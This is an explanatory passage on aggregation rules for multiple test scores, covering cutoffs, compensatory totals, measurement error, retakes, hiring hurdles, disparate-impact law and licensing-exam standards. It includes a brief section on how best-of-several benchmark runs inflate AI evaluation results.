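Roy and Bouyssou could not talk to the power company, so they had to infer the importance of the criteria from the earlier study. They chose the veto thresholds themselves and say that the choice mainly reflects their own view of the problem. But they tried more than 100 sets of parameters, and Site 1 stayed near the bottom in all of them.

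### Objections and defences

The most familiar objection to cutoffs is that one point can decide the result. With cutoffs of 60 on four abilities, a candidate who scores 100, 100, 100 and 59 fails, while one who scores 60 on all four passes. Because test scores contain random error, some narrow failures are mistakes. A gradual rule like the one in ELECTRE III makes the change less abrupt, but a board that has to pass or fail each candidate still needs a cutoff.

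Cutoffs also throw away information. With a cutoff of 60, R's 100 on knowledge counts the same as Q's 65. This matters if knowledge beyond the cutoff is useful, but not if the decision only requires enough knowledge for the job.

The main defence of vetoes is that some losses should not be traded for gains elsewhere. A cheaper power plant may not justify a greater risk to the people living near it, however large the saving. Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski (2007), in *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria*, go further and claim that outside economics, decisions spanning several disciplines usually do not allow such trade-offs, though they offer no data. Even if the principle is right, it does not determine where the veto should begin. Under the simple version of ELECTRE, with a veto at 40, P loses one of its four votes if the memory gap is 39 and is blocked completely if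 it is 40, but few people's values change that abruptly.

Wierzbicki and colleagues also argue that weighted sums favour unbalanced options. In an example they credit to Pekka Korhonen, product A scores 10 on quality and 0 on cost (it is very expensive), product B scores 0 and 10, and product C scores 4.5 on both. No weights put C first, because C always scores 4.5 and the better of A and B always scores at least 5. They report a similar effect from a Polish law that required public bodies to publish their criteria and weights before inviting bids. Officials had to choose either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one. Some added restrictions to exclude the extremes, and others added vague criteria such as "degree of satisfaction", which made the process less transparent.

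This is a good argument against linear scoring, but it does not rule out compensation. If the value of each score is its square root, C totals about 4.2 and A and B about 3.2 each, so C ranks first in an additive model with curved value functions.

The argument from weak data is stronger. Roy and Slowinski describe two cases, in highway maintenance and emergency medicine, where the analysts could find no meaningful way to convert the original scales to a common one. The analysts instead asked experts to sort known cases into categories and derived "if … then" rules from the results. Such a rule might place an AI system in the "good" category or better if its knowledge score is at least 60 and its memory score is at least 50. Each rule is a set of cutoffs, so it works without a common scale. A set of these rules can allow compensation, although Roy and Slowinski say the rules do not. If another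 rule places a system in the same category with a memory score of 30 when its knowledge score is at least 90, high knowledge makes up for weak memory.

Defenders also say that noncompensatory rules are transparent. A candidate who fails a conjunctive rule can find out which score was too low, whereas a candidate who fails on a weighted total could have made up the points anywhere. ELECTRE is much harder to explain. Roy and Bouyssou concede that its importance weights and veto thresholds are often difficult to interpret, and they consider its results meaningful only after the analyst has tried many plausible values for them.

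## How measurement error affects each rule

A candidate who scores 59 on a test with a cutoff of 60 might have scored 62 on another day or with different questions. A candidate's *true score* is the average they would get if they were tested many times, and *measurement error* is the random difference between that average and their score on a single test. The *standard error of measurement* is the typical size of this difference.

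Measurement error leads to two kinds of mistake. In a *false pass*, the candidate passes on their observed scores but would fail on their true scores. A *false failure* is the reverse. Both definitions apply the same rule to the true and observed scores, so a verdict can be free of both mistakes even if the rule is a poor one.

Suppose an examination has five sections, and a candidate's true score on each is 1.28 standard errors above the cutoff. If the errors are normally distributed, the candidate passes any one section 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are also independent across sections, the candidate passes all five 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A conjunctive rule therefore fails this candidate 41 per cent of the time, although their true score is above the cutoff on every section.

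Now suppose the board adds up the five scores and sets the cutoff for the total at the sum of the section cutoffs. The candidate's margins add up to 6.4 times the standard error of one section. Because the errors partly cancel, the standard error of the total is only √5, or about 2.24, times that of one section. The candidate is therefore 2.86 standard errors above the cutoff and passes about 99.8 per cent of the time.

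A disjunctive rule has the opposite problem. A candidate whose true score is 1.645 standard errors below the cutoff on each of ten sections has a 5 per cent chance of passing each section but a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least one. With a cutoff on the total, the same candidate would pass about once in ten million attempts.

These examples favour the total because each candidate is equally good, or equally bad, on every section. A candidate who is far above four cutoffs but one standard error below the fifth passes under a conjunctive rule 16 per cent of the time and on the total almost every time. If the job requires competence on all five sections, switching to the total would reduce random errors but pass this candidate.

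### Rules between the extremes

A counting rule makes both kinds of mistake less likely because it allows for a few unusual results. The candidate with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five sections passes at least four of them 92 per cent of the time. The candidate with a 5 per cent chance of passing each of ten sections passes at least two of them only 9 per cent of the time.

Another compromise is to require a certain average and a lower minimum on each section. Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, calls this a complex compensatory rule and notes that universities usually allow compensation between courses only within such limits. If the minimum on each section is one standard error below the old cutoff, the candidate who is 1.28 standard errors above the old cutoff on every section passes about 94 per cent of the time. But the candidate who is strong on four sections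 and one standard error below the old cutoff on the fifth passes half the time, up from 16 per cent.

Error also distorts rules that produce numbers. Suppose a system has a true score of 60 on each of four abilities, and the standard error is 5 points on each. Over repeated testing, its mean score averages 60, but its minimum averages about 55 and its maximum about 65, because the minimum comes from whichever test went worst and the maximum from whichever went best. The minimum is much less biased for a system with one clear weakness. P's memory score of 20 is so far below its other scores that memory will almost always be its minimum, so its minimum averages about 20.

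A lexicographic ranking depends heavily on the error in one test. If one applicant's true score on the most important ability is 5 points higher than another's, and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the weaker applicant scores higher 24 per cent of the time. If the stronger applicant leads by 5 points on all four abilities, ranking by the mean reduces the chance of a wrong order to 8 per cent. If the applicants' true scores on the most important ability are equal, chance largely decides the lexicographic ranking, because the observed scores rarely tie and so the rule seldom uses the other abilities.

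### Reliability and correlation

The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from differences in true scores. The standard error equals the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). With a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.75, for example, the standard error is 5 points, and a margin of 1.28 standard errors is 6.4 points. If the reliability rises to 0.90, the standard error falls to about 3.2 points, and a candidate whose true scores are 6.4 points above the cutoff on each of five tests passes a conjunctive rule 90 per cent of the time instead of 59.

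Dividing an examination into more sections makes each section less reliable. If an examiner cuts a uniform test with a reliability of 0.90 into five equal parts, each part has a reliability of only about 0.64. A conjunctive rule on the parts therefore gives the candidate more chances to fail, and luck has more effect on the result of each part.

The reliability of a total score also depends on how strongly its sections correlate. If five sections each have a reliability of 0.75 and are uncorrelated, their total has a reliability of 0.75. If every pair of sections correlates at 0.5, the total's reliability rises to 0.92, because the true scores tend to rise and fall together while the errors partly cancel.

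Under a conjunctive rule, the effect of measurement error depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose half the candidates truly reach the cutoff on each of the five sections. If the abilities are uncorrelated, only one candidate in 32 deserves to pass all five, and only 40 per cent of those candidates do. The rule still gives the correct verdict 96 per cent of the time, because nearly all candidates deserve to fail and do fail, but failing everyone would be correct 97 per cent of the time. If the abilities are perfectly correlated, half the candidates deserve to pass, and 53 per cent of those do. The share of correct verdicts falls to 76 per cent, but *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance, rises from 0.38 to 0.53.

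This helps explain why Douglas and Mislevy (2010), in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*, consider the choice of agreement measure so important. They fit a statistical model to one set of test scores, use it to simulate repeated testings, and apply the decision rule to the true and simulated scores. Comparing the verdicts from the true scores with those from the simulated scores shows how accurate the rule is, and comparing two simulated testings shows how often a candidate would get the same verdict twice.

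Douglas (2007), in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, ran simulations that varied the number of tests, the correlation between them and the number of attempts allowed. She also applied the method to data from the GED Tests, an American examination for adults who did not finish high school. The compensatory rule performed well in almost all conditions, while the conjunctive and disjunctive rules often had opposite results. Combining highly correlated tests made decisions more reliable, but allowing more attempts had mixed effects.

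### Retakes

Retakes reduce false failures but increase false passes. A rule that allows three attempts is disjunctive across attempts, since one success is enough. The table shows how often four candidates pass if they can retake whatever they failed, assuming they learn nothing between attempts and their measurement errors are independent each time.

| Rule and candidate | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
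|---|---|---|---|
| All five sections; 1.28 standard errors above every cutoff | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| All five sections; one standard error below one cutoff, far above the rest | 16% | 29% | 40% |
| Any of ten sections; 1.645 standard errors below every cutoff | 40% | 64% | 79% |
| Total score; one standard error of the total below the cutoff | 16% | 29% | 40% |

Retakes therefore help most where the conjunctive rule is weakest, because they give good candidates another chance after one bad result. A disjunctive rule already allows too many lucky passes, and retakes allow more. A total score is also vulnerable to this, since a candidate just below the total cutoff gains as much from extra attempts as one just below a single section cutoff.

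If the candidate in the first row had to pass all five sections in the same sitting, three attempts would give them a 93 per cent chance of passing instead of 99.5 per cent. Candidates who study between attempts may raise their true scores, in which case a later pass can be correct.

### Medical students in Heidelberg

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, applied Douglas and Mislevy's method to 147 medical students at Heidelberg University. The students had to pass two written examinations and a practical one, and could retake each twice. Every examination had a reliability above 0.75, which is usually considered satisfactory.

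The model estimated that 2.3 per cent of the students, or about three, did not meet the requirements on at least one examination. Without retakes, 17 per cent of these unqualified students would pass all three examinations, and 3.5 per cent of the qualified students would fail. Because there were far more qualified students, they made up nearly two-thirds of the expected failures, or about five students out of eight.

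With retakes, the share of qualified students who failed dropped to 0.23 per cent, but 53 per cent of the unqualified students eventually passed. Möltner and colleagues assumed that students know no more at the second or third attempt than at the first, which they concede is unrealistic if students who fail then concentrate on the material.

The combined verdict had a kappa of 0.49, almost as high as that of the best single examination, so the least reliable examination did not control the conjunctive verdict, contrary to a common claim. All four verdicts were still poor at identifying unqualified students. Most of these students were close enough to a cutoff that a little luck could put them over it, and ordinary examinations contain few questions that separate candidates at that level.

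These figures depend heavily on the model because only seven students failed at least one examination. The model predicted 7.8, which is close, but with so few failures this is a weak test. Möltner and colleagues also note that their transformation of the scores moved very weak students closer to the cutoffs, which may have made some obvious failures look doubtful.

One suggestion is to give everyone an ordinary exam with a high cutoff, then give those who fall below it a second exam with questions that best separate candidates near the minimum standard. Strong candidates would pass the first exam, and the second would measure the doubtful ones more precisely. This would suit a licensing board, whose main purpose is to protect the public, as Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) explain in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*.

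### Gifted programmes and learning disabilities

American schools often use several measures to choose students for gifted programmes. McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014), in *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, compared how the "and", "or" and "mean" rules affect the number of students identified, how much those students differ in ability and how accurate the decisions are. They also simulated the multiple-criteria system that Georgia requires.

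The table shows how much the choice of rule can matter for a school that uses three equally reliable tests. It gives the chance that the school identifies a student whose true score is one standard error below or above the cutoff on all three.

| Rule | One standard error below | One standard error above |
|---|---|---|
| "And" | 0.4% | 60% |
| "Mean" | 4% | 96% |
| "Or" | 40% | 99.6% |

The "mean" rule makes the fewest mistakes when the two kinds of student are equally common. A school that can easily move a misplaced student might still prefer the "or" rule, because that rule misses hardly anyone.

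Many schools in effect use an "and" rule, because they test only nominated students. If teachers nominate half of the gifted students and the test identifies three-quarters of those, the school finds 37.5 per cent of its gifted students. McBee, Peters and Miller found in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification* that under common conditions a school can easily miss more than 60 per cent of its gifted students.

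Measurement error causes a further problem for rules that depend on an uneven profile, such as methods that identify learning disabilities from a pattern of cognitive strengths and weaknesses. These rules compare a person's scores with one another, and the difference between two scores contains the error of both. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the difference is only 0.75. A higher correlation between abilities makes the total more reliable but the difference less reliable.

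Stuebing, Fletcher and colleagues simulated three of these methods and compared the classifications based on observed scores with those based on true scores. All three rarely flagged people who did not meet the criteria, but they missed many who did, and most of the people they flagged were false positives. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the simulated population met the criteria. For example, in a population of 10,000 with 200 true cases, a method that finds half of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else will flag 100 people correctly and 196 wrongly.

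### Repeated runs of AI systems

AI systems often give different answers to the same question, because many of them choose their words partly at random. Running a benchmark several times and reporting the best result is like letting a candidate retake an examination and keep the best score. Suppose a system's scores average 58, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. With a cutoff of 60, it passes a single run 16 per cent of the time. The best of five runs passes 58 per cent of the time and the best of ten passes 82 per cent, while the average of five runs passes only about 1 per cent of the time.

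If an evaluator applies a conjunctive rule to single runs on many benchmarks, the result tends to understate capability, because a capable system is likely to fail at least one benchmark by chance. Averaging several runs on each benchmark reduces this problem, but it does not remove the luck of which questions the benchmark contains, because every run uses the same ones.

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know the best of several attempts. A system that solves a programming problem on 20 per cent of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89 per cent of the time. A programmer with a dependable automatic test can run all ten attempts and keep one that works, but someone who cannot check the answers has to pick one blindly and succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

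## Hiring by total score or by successive cutoffs

An employer with several tests has to decide how to combine the scores and when to give each test. In *compensatory selection*, every applicant takes every test, and the employer hires those with the highest weighted totals. In *multiple-hurdle selection*, the employer gives everyone the first test, rejects those who score below a cutoff, and repeats the process with each later test for those who remain. This is the conjunctive rule that Dawes studied in 1964, applied one test at a time.

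With fixed cutoffs, the order of the tests affects the cost but not who gets through, because a successful applicant has to pass all of them. The order can change who gets through if the employer sets a cutoff on the first test and then takes the top scorers on the second from those who passed, because applicants need only pass the first test but have to outscore one another on the second.

Hurdles discard more information than other cutoffs because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done on later tests. A total uses every score but doesn't show which one was low.

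### Cost and expected performance

The *validity* of a selection test is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. Researchers can observe performance only for people who were hired, whose scores usually vary less than those of all applicants, so they adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier adjustments had been too large. They estimated a validity of .42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, and .31 for cognitive ability tests. The usual figure for both had been .51.

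Suppose 500 people apply for 100 jobs. A cognitive test costs $100 per applicant and a structured interview $900, and an employee who performs one standard deviation better than another is worth $60,000 more to the employer. These amounts follow a worked example in *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, software documentation that gives no currency. The table uses the 2022 validities and assumes that scores are normally distributed, the two tests are uncorrelated, and everyone offered a job accepts. The total score weights each test score by its validity, and performance is in standard deviations above the average applicant.

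| Design | Interviews | Testing cost | Performance of those hired | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes both; best totals | 500 | $500,000 | 0.73 | $3.88 million |
| Top half on the test; best totals | 250 | $275,000 | 0.69 | $3.88 million |
| Top half on the test; best interviews | 250 | $275,000 | 0.65 | $3.64 million |
| Top quarter on the test; best interviews | 125 | $162,500 | 0.54 | $3.08 million |

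Testing everyone produces the best employees, but it is no more profitable than rejecting half the applicants on the cheap test and ranking the rest by total score. An employer who interviews the same 250 people but ignores their test scores loses about $240,000, although reusing those scores would cost nothing. If a standard deviation of performance is worth only $10,000, rejecting half and then ranking by total score nets $417,000, while testing everyone nets $231,000. The two are equally profitable when a standard deviation is worth just under $60,000.

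Hurdles that ignore earlier scores can lead an employer to reject applicants with higher expected performance than those it hires. In the third design, an applicant who is slightly below average on the test never gets an interview, even if they would have scored two standard deviations above average in the interview and so have an expected performance of about 0.8. An applicant who is barely above average on the test and 0.3 standard deviations above average in the interview gets a job, with an expected performance of 0.13.

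The strictest design also produces worse employees than using no cognitive test. An employer who interviewed everyone and hired the best fifth would get an average performance of 0.59, against 0.54 for the strict hurdle. The hurdle rejects three-quarters of the applicants on the weaker predictor, so the employer then has to hire 100 of the remaining 125 by interview. A second predictor that would add value to a well-weighted total can therefore lower average performance when used as a hurdle. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* examines when the choice between a total score and a hurdle changes the value of adding a test.

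The order of the tests affects the cost. If the third design ran in reverse, with the same cutoffs and the interview first, the same 100 people would get the jobs, but the employer would spend $470,000 instead of $275,000.

These figures depend on the invented prices and on two convenient tests. Ock and Oswald (2018), in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, compared the designs by simulation. They note that compensatory selection is generally more reliable, but that giving every applicant all the tests takes time and money. According to the textbook chapter *Usefulness of Selection Devices*, their compensatory designs generally had higher overall utility even after subtracting the cost of the extra testing. That fits the table, where the saving from a strict hurdle is small compared with the value of better employees. The compensatory advantage would not hold for a job in which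 good and bad workers produce nearly the same, or for an employer with thousands of applicants for a few posts.

### Hurdles and group differences

A hurdle can also change who gets hired when groups of applicants have different average scores. Suppose group B averages 0.8 standard deviations lower than group A on the cognitive test and 0.2 lower in the interview. The table compares five designs, each hiring 20 per cent of group A.

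| Design | Share of group B hired | B's rate divided by A's | Performance of those hired from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of A pass the test, then 80% the interview | 5.2% | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 50% pass the test, then 40% the interview | 6.9% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 80% pass the test, then 25% the interview | 9.9% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Interview only | 14.9% | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Total score | 7.0% | 0.35 | 0.73 |

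Relaxing the first hurdle so that 80 per cent of applicants pass instead of 50 barely lowers expected performance and raises group B's relative hiring rate from 0.34 to 0.49, though the employer has to interview many more people. Hiring by total score gives the best expected performance, but group B's relative hiring rate is no higher than with the middle hurdle, because the cognitive test has a substantial weight in the total.

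Sackett and Roth (1996), in *Multi-stage selection strategies*, simulated how various designs affect job performance and minority hiring. They found that each strategy's merits depended on conditions at the screening and selection stages, which ruled out simple conclusions. One would expect this from the table, where changing one cutoff moves a two-hurdle design from worse than the total score in both columns to better than it for group B.

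Later researchers looked for good designs instead of one best rule. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2006), in *Predicting adverse impact and multistage mean criterion performance in selection*, derived formulas for the cost, the quality of the people hired and the differences in hiring rates between groups, so that an employer could compare designs without a simulation. Finch, Edwards and Wallace (2009) simulated the trade-off between performance and minority hiring across many multistage strategies. Hiring more minority applicants often lowered expected performance, but some strategies balanced the two much better than others.

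Hurdles also distort the estimates of group differences that employers need to compare designs. *Prior Selection Causes Biased Estimates of Standardized Ethnic Group Differences* showed by simulation that screening on one test makes the gap on a second test look too small. In the example above, the average gap on the cognitive test falls from 0.8 to 0.23 among people who score above group A's average. A second test with a true gap of 0.5 that correlates at 0.5 with the first within each group would show a gap of only about 0.2 among those people. An employer who relied on that figure and moved the second test to the front would get a much larger gap than expected.

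### The four-fifths rule

In American law, these differences can make a hurdle illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended the ban to *disparate impact*, so a neutral requirement that excludes one group much more often than another can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

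Duke Power required a high-school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests for entry to its better-paid departments. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) reports that white employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet these requirements. The company could not show that either requirement had much to do with the work, and people who had entered those departments without a diploma or the tests were performing satisfactorily.

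Four federal agencies set out how to apply this principle in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978). Under the Guidelines' best-known provision, the *four-fifths rule*, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, and the employer then has to show that the procedure is valid for the job.

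All five designs in the last table fail this test, but the result depends on how many people the employer hires as well as on the size of the gap. The interview alone gives a ratio of 0.74 when the employer hires a fifth of group A, and 0.84 when it hires half.

In small samples, the rule can also flag differences that are due to chance. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, tested it on simulated two-hurdle systems in which the groups did not differ. If 200 applicants from one group and 50 from another each have a 20 per cent chance of being hired, the smaller group's hiring rate will fall below four-fifths of the larger group's about a quarter of the time. The Guidelines allow for this by telling regulators to consider sample size and statistical significance.

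Under the Guidelines, an employer should normally set a cutoff at a level consistent with acceptable proficiency among the existing workforce. If there are so many good applicants that nobody near that level has a chance of being hired, the employer may use a higher cutoff but should consider the adverse impact. Ranking applicants by score requires stronger evidence than using a cutoff, because the employer must show that higher scores go with better performance.

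### Connecticut v. Teal

Under the Guidelines, the agencies would usually not examine the individual parts of a selection process if the process as a whole had no adverse impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the lack of overall adverse impact was also a defence against a lawsuit.

The Connecticut welfare department required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written examination before it considered anything else. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54 per cent), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80 per cent). The ratio of the two pass rates was 0.68, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths test. The department then chose among those who had passed, considering their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, loosely, their seniority. It promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23 per cent) and 35 of the 259 white candidates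 (13.5 per cent).

Four Black employees who had failed the examination sued, and the Court ruled in their favour by five votes to four. Justice Brennan reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so promoting other Black candidates did not help someone whom an unjustified examination had excluded. The department therefore had to show that the examination was related to the job.

Justice Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so the result for the group should matter. He also pointed out that an employer could avoid the ruling by combining the test with other factors in a single decision. The case depends heavily on the aggregation rule, because if the department had added the examination score to the other evidence, the examination alone would have excluded no one and there would have been no separate pass rate to compare.

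Using total scores can still lead to lawsuits. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had ranked firefighters for promotion by a total that gave 60 per cent weight to a written exam and 40 per cent to an oral one. White candidates did better, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Its defenders argued that weighting the written exam at 30 per cent and the oral at 70 would have let it consider Black candidates for the vacant posts. The Court found no evidence that the original weights were arbitrary and ruled that discarding the results was itself discrimination.

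### The Guidelines in 2026

The Trump administration has spent two years trying to dismantle this system. Paretti reported in September 2025 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, was about to close almost all its pending cases that alleged only disparate impact. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Guidelines unconstitutional. The office argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to hire by race, and it uses New Haven's decision as an example. It also argues that aptitude tests are presumptively related to the job, and that an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose.

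The opinion also objects to the evidence the Guidelines require. Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) counts between 19 and 34 items that an employer must document, depending on the type of validity study. The opinion requires plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, which is easier when that practice is a separate hurdle than when it is one part of a total score. Under this reading, plaintiffs would have difficulty at the next step, because the employer could defend almost any plausible test.

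On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the Guidelines' advice on adverse impact and validation, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency planned to publish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. Until then, the EEOC's version of the Guidelines continues to apply to private employers. The Office of Personnel Management had already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July, but it still requires federal agencies to base their hiring practices on sound job analysis (OPM, 2026).

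Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and withdrawing the Guidelines would not repeal that law or overrule *Teal*. Rejected applicants can still sue, and some states, including New Jersey, have their own rules. The four-fifths comparison may also outlast the Guidelines, because some audits of AI hiring tools use it.

### When an employer needs a cutoff

The best reason for a cutoff is that people below some level cannot do an essential part of the job, as with the eyesight check for drivers. If performance instead rises steadily with the score, any cutoff is chosen for convenience, and an applicant just below it will perform almost as well as one just above.

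For mental ability tests, the evidence mostly suggests that job performance rises steadily with score. Coward and Sackett (1990), in *Linearity of Ability-Performance Relationships*, looked for bends in this relationship in 174 studies and found them no more often than chance would produce. This is strong evidence against a threshold in the middle of the score range, but weaker evidence against one at the bottom, because people with very low scores are seldom hired and so seldom appear in such studies.

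Requirements for years of experience have less support. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2019) pooled 81 studies and found that work experience before hiring correlated at only about .06 with later performance. An employer who requires five years' experience therefore excludes many people based on something that hardly predicts how well they would do.

Job analysts try to find real minimums by watching employees, interviewing supervisors and listing the tasks. They ask experienced workers how often each task comes up and how serious a mistake would be. Then they link the important tasks to particular skills and ask whether a new employee needs each skill on the first day. The Guidelines do not let an employer justify a test by its content if the test measures something employees will learn on the job.

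The hardest step is finding the level. Analysts can often measure the demands of physical and sensory tasks directly, for example by weighing the equipment a firefighter has to carry up a ladder. For knowledge and judgement, they usually ask experts to picture a barely acceptable new employee and say what that person would have to know. Buster, Roth and Bobko (2005) describe a procedure of this kind, which a federal court accepted, for setting education and experience requirements. Experts can still be wrong, particularly if they have the qualification themselves and assume that everyone needs it.

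An analyst can check where a cutoff is set by testing people on both sides of it. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants to its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the cutoff had to measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. The authority then presented evidence that people who passed the run succeeded on 70 to 90 per cent of the job standards, compared with 5 to 20 per cent for those who failed, and the court upheld the requirement in 2002.

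That is a large difference, but some people who failed the run did meet the job standards. As with any noisy hurdle, some people will also miss the time on a bad day.

A minimum also depends on how the employer divides the work. If every firefighter may have to carry a casualty alone, each one needs the strength to do it. If crews always work in pairs, the employer could set a lower minimum for each person or a minimum for the pair. Under a minimum for the pair, one firefighter's strength can make up for the other's weakness.

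## Licensing examinations, and what it means when an AI passes one

The boards that license lawyers, accountants and doctors also have to set a defensible minimum for a whole profession, and decide whether a high score on one exam paper can make up for a low score on another.

### How American boards combine papers

The National Conference of Bar Examiners writes the Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use to test new lawyers. Multiple-choice questions count for 50 per cent of the total score, essays for 30 per cent and practical tasks, such as drafting a memo, for 20 per cent. The maximum score is 400 points, and each state sets its own cutoff. Texas requires 270, according to the Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Scoring and Weighting the Texas Bar Exam (UBE)*.

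The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) score is a weighted sum with no minimum on any part. The multiple-choice and written halves are each worth 200 points, so a candidate who scores 158 on the multiple-choice half needs only 112 on the written half to reach the Texas passing score of 270. A candidate who fails in Texas with 268 can still become a lawyer in a state with a cutoff of 266, because states accept transferred scores that meet their own standard (The Bar Examiner's *What Is the UBE?*).

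In July 2026 some states switched to a new version of the bar examination, called NextGen, while others will keep the old one for a year or more. Multiple-choice questions count for 49 per cent, sets of linked questions for 21 per cent and practical tasks for 30 per cent, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability*. Candidates receive one score between 500 and 750, and most states that have chosen a cutoff put it between 610 and 620. The new examination does not give candidates separate scores for the two halves, as the old one did.

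Kansas judges a transferred score on the new examination by the cutoff in the place where the candidate took the exam. It accepts a 612 earned in a state with a cutoff of 610 but rejects a 612 earned in a state with a cutoff of 620.

Schwartz (2026), who heads NCBE's psychometric work, argues that a board should base its decision on the most reliable score it has, which is almost always the total. Reliability is a good reason to avoid cutoffs on short sections, but it does not settle whether a state should license someone who knows a lot of rules and writes badly. That depends on what lawyers need to be able to do.

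Accountants face a stricter rule. A candidate for the Certified Public Accountant (CPA) licence must score at least 75, on a scale from 0 to 99, in each of four sections (AICPA, *Learn more about CPA Exam scoring and pass rates*, 2025). Every candidate takes auditing, financial accounting, and taxation and regulation, and chooses the fourth section from business analysis, information systems and tax planning. Within a section, multiple-choice questions and short case studies count toward one score, usually with equal weight.

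In the first half of 2025, the pass rates in the three compulsory sections were 47, 43 and 63 per cent. If results in the three sections were independent, 13 per cent of candidates would pass all of them at the first attempt, and if they were perfectly correlated, up to 43 per cent would. These estimates are rough because different people sit each section and the rates include retakes. Candidates choose their fourth section, which adds a disjunctive element because strength in one speciality is enough. Tax planning had a pass rate of 79 per cent and business analysis 43 per cent, and the licence is the same whichever section the candidate chooses.

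Doctors have to pass three examinations, called Steps, at different points in their training. USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring* gives the current cutoffs as 196 for Step 1, 218 for the knowledge test in Step 2 and 200 for Step 3. Within each Step, right answers make up for wrong ones, and a candidate typically needs to answer about 60 per cent of the questions correctly. Step 3 also includes simulated patients, whose weight is no greater than their share of the testing time (USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*).

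The accountants' and doctors' systems are thus compensatory within a paper and conjunctive across papers. Each paper is long enough to give a fairly reliable score on its own, which limits accidental failures. Candidates also can't make up for failing one subject by doing well in another.

Japan's bar examination combines a required total with low minimum scores in separate parts, the mixed rule that Yocarini described for universities. In the multiple-choice stage of 2025, candidates needed 81 of 175 points overall and at least 40 per cent in each of constitutional, civil and criminal law, according to the Ministry of Justice's *令和７年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果* (2025). Of 3,815 candidates, 913 failed, and 586 were below the minimum in constitutional law, though many may have missed the total as well. The final result combines the multiple-choice and essay scores. Candidates needed 770 points in all and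 at least 25 per cent in each of four groups of essay subjects (Ministry of Justice, *令和７年司法試験の採点結果*).

### Choosing the cutoff

For the NextGen examination, NCBE spent two days training more than 80 people from 43 jurisdictions to recognise a "minimally qualified candidate". It then used their judgements to help identify a range of passing scores (NCBE, *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range*, 2025).

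In the best-known procedure for such panels, named after William Angoff, each panellist estimates how many out of 100 barely qualified candidates would answer each question correctly. Added together as proportions, the estimates give the average score the panellist expects from these candidates. A panellist who expects 60 in 100 to answer each of 200 questions correctly proposes a cutoff of 120, and the board averages the panellists' proposals.

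Panels can be too strict or too lenient, so NCBE also compared the scores of people who had sat both the old examination and a prototype of the new one, and modelled how various cutoffs would change the pass rate. The recommended range of 610 to 620 corresponds point for point to 260 to 270 on the old scale, so a state that follows the advice keeps roughly its old standard. Ten points make a real difference to the pass rate, as *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) estimates that 22 per cent of first-time candidates score below 260 and 31 per cent below 270.

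The doctors' examination goes through a similar review every three or four years. A committee of doctors, teachers, state officials and members of the public considers surveys, score trends, the test's precision and the recommendations of independent panels. In 2025 it raised the Step 2 cutoff from 214 to 218 (USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025)). Six months earlier it had considered the same kinds of evidence for Step 1 and left that cutoff unchanged (USMLE's *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1* (2024)).

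All these procedures start from a judgement about people, and a panel's cutoff can be no better than its idea of a barely competent beginner.

### GPT-4 and the top 10 per cent

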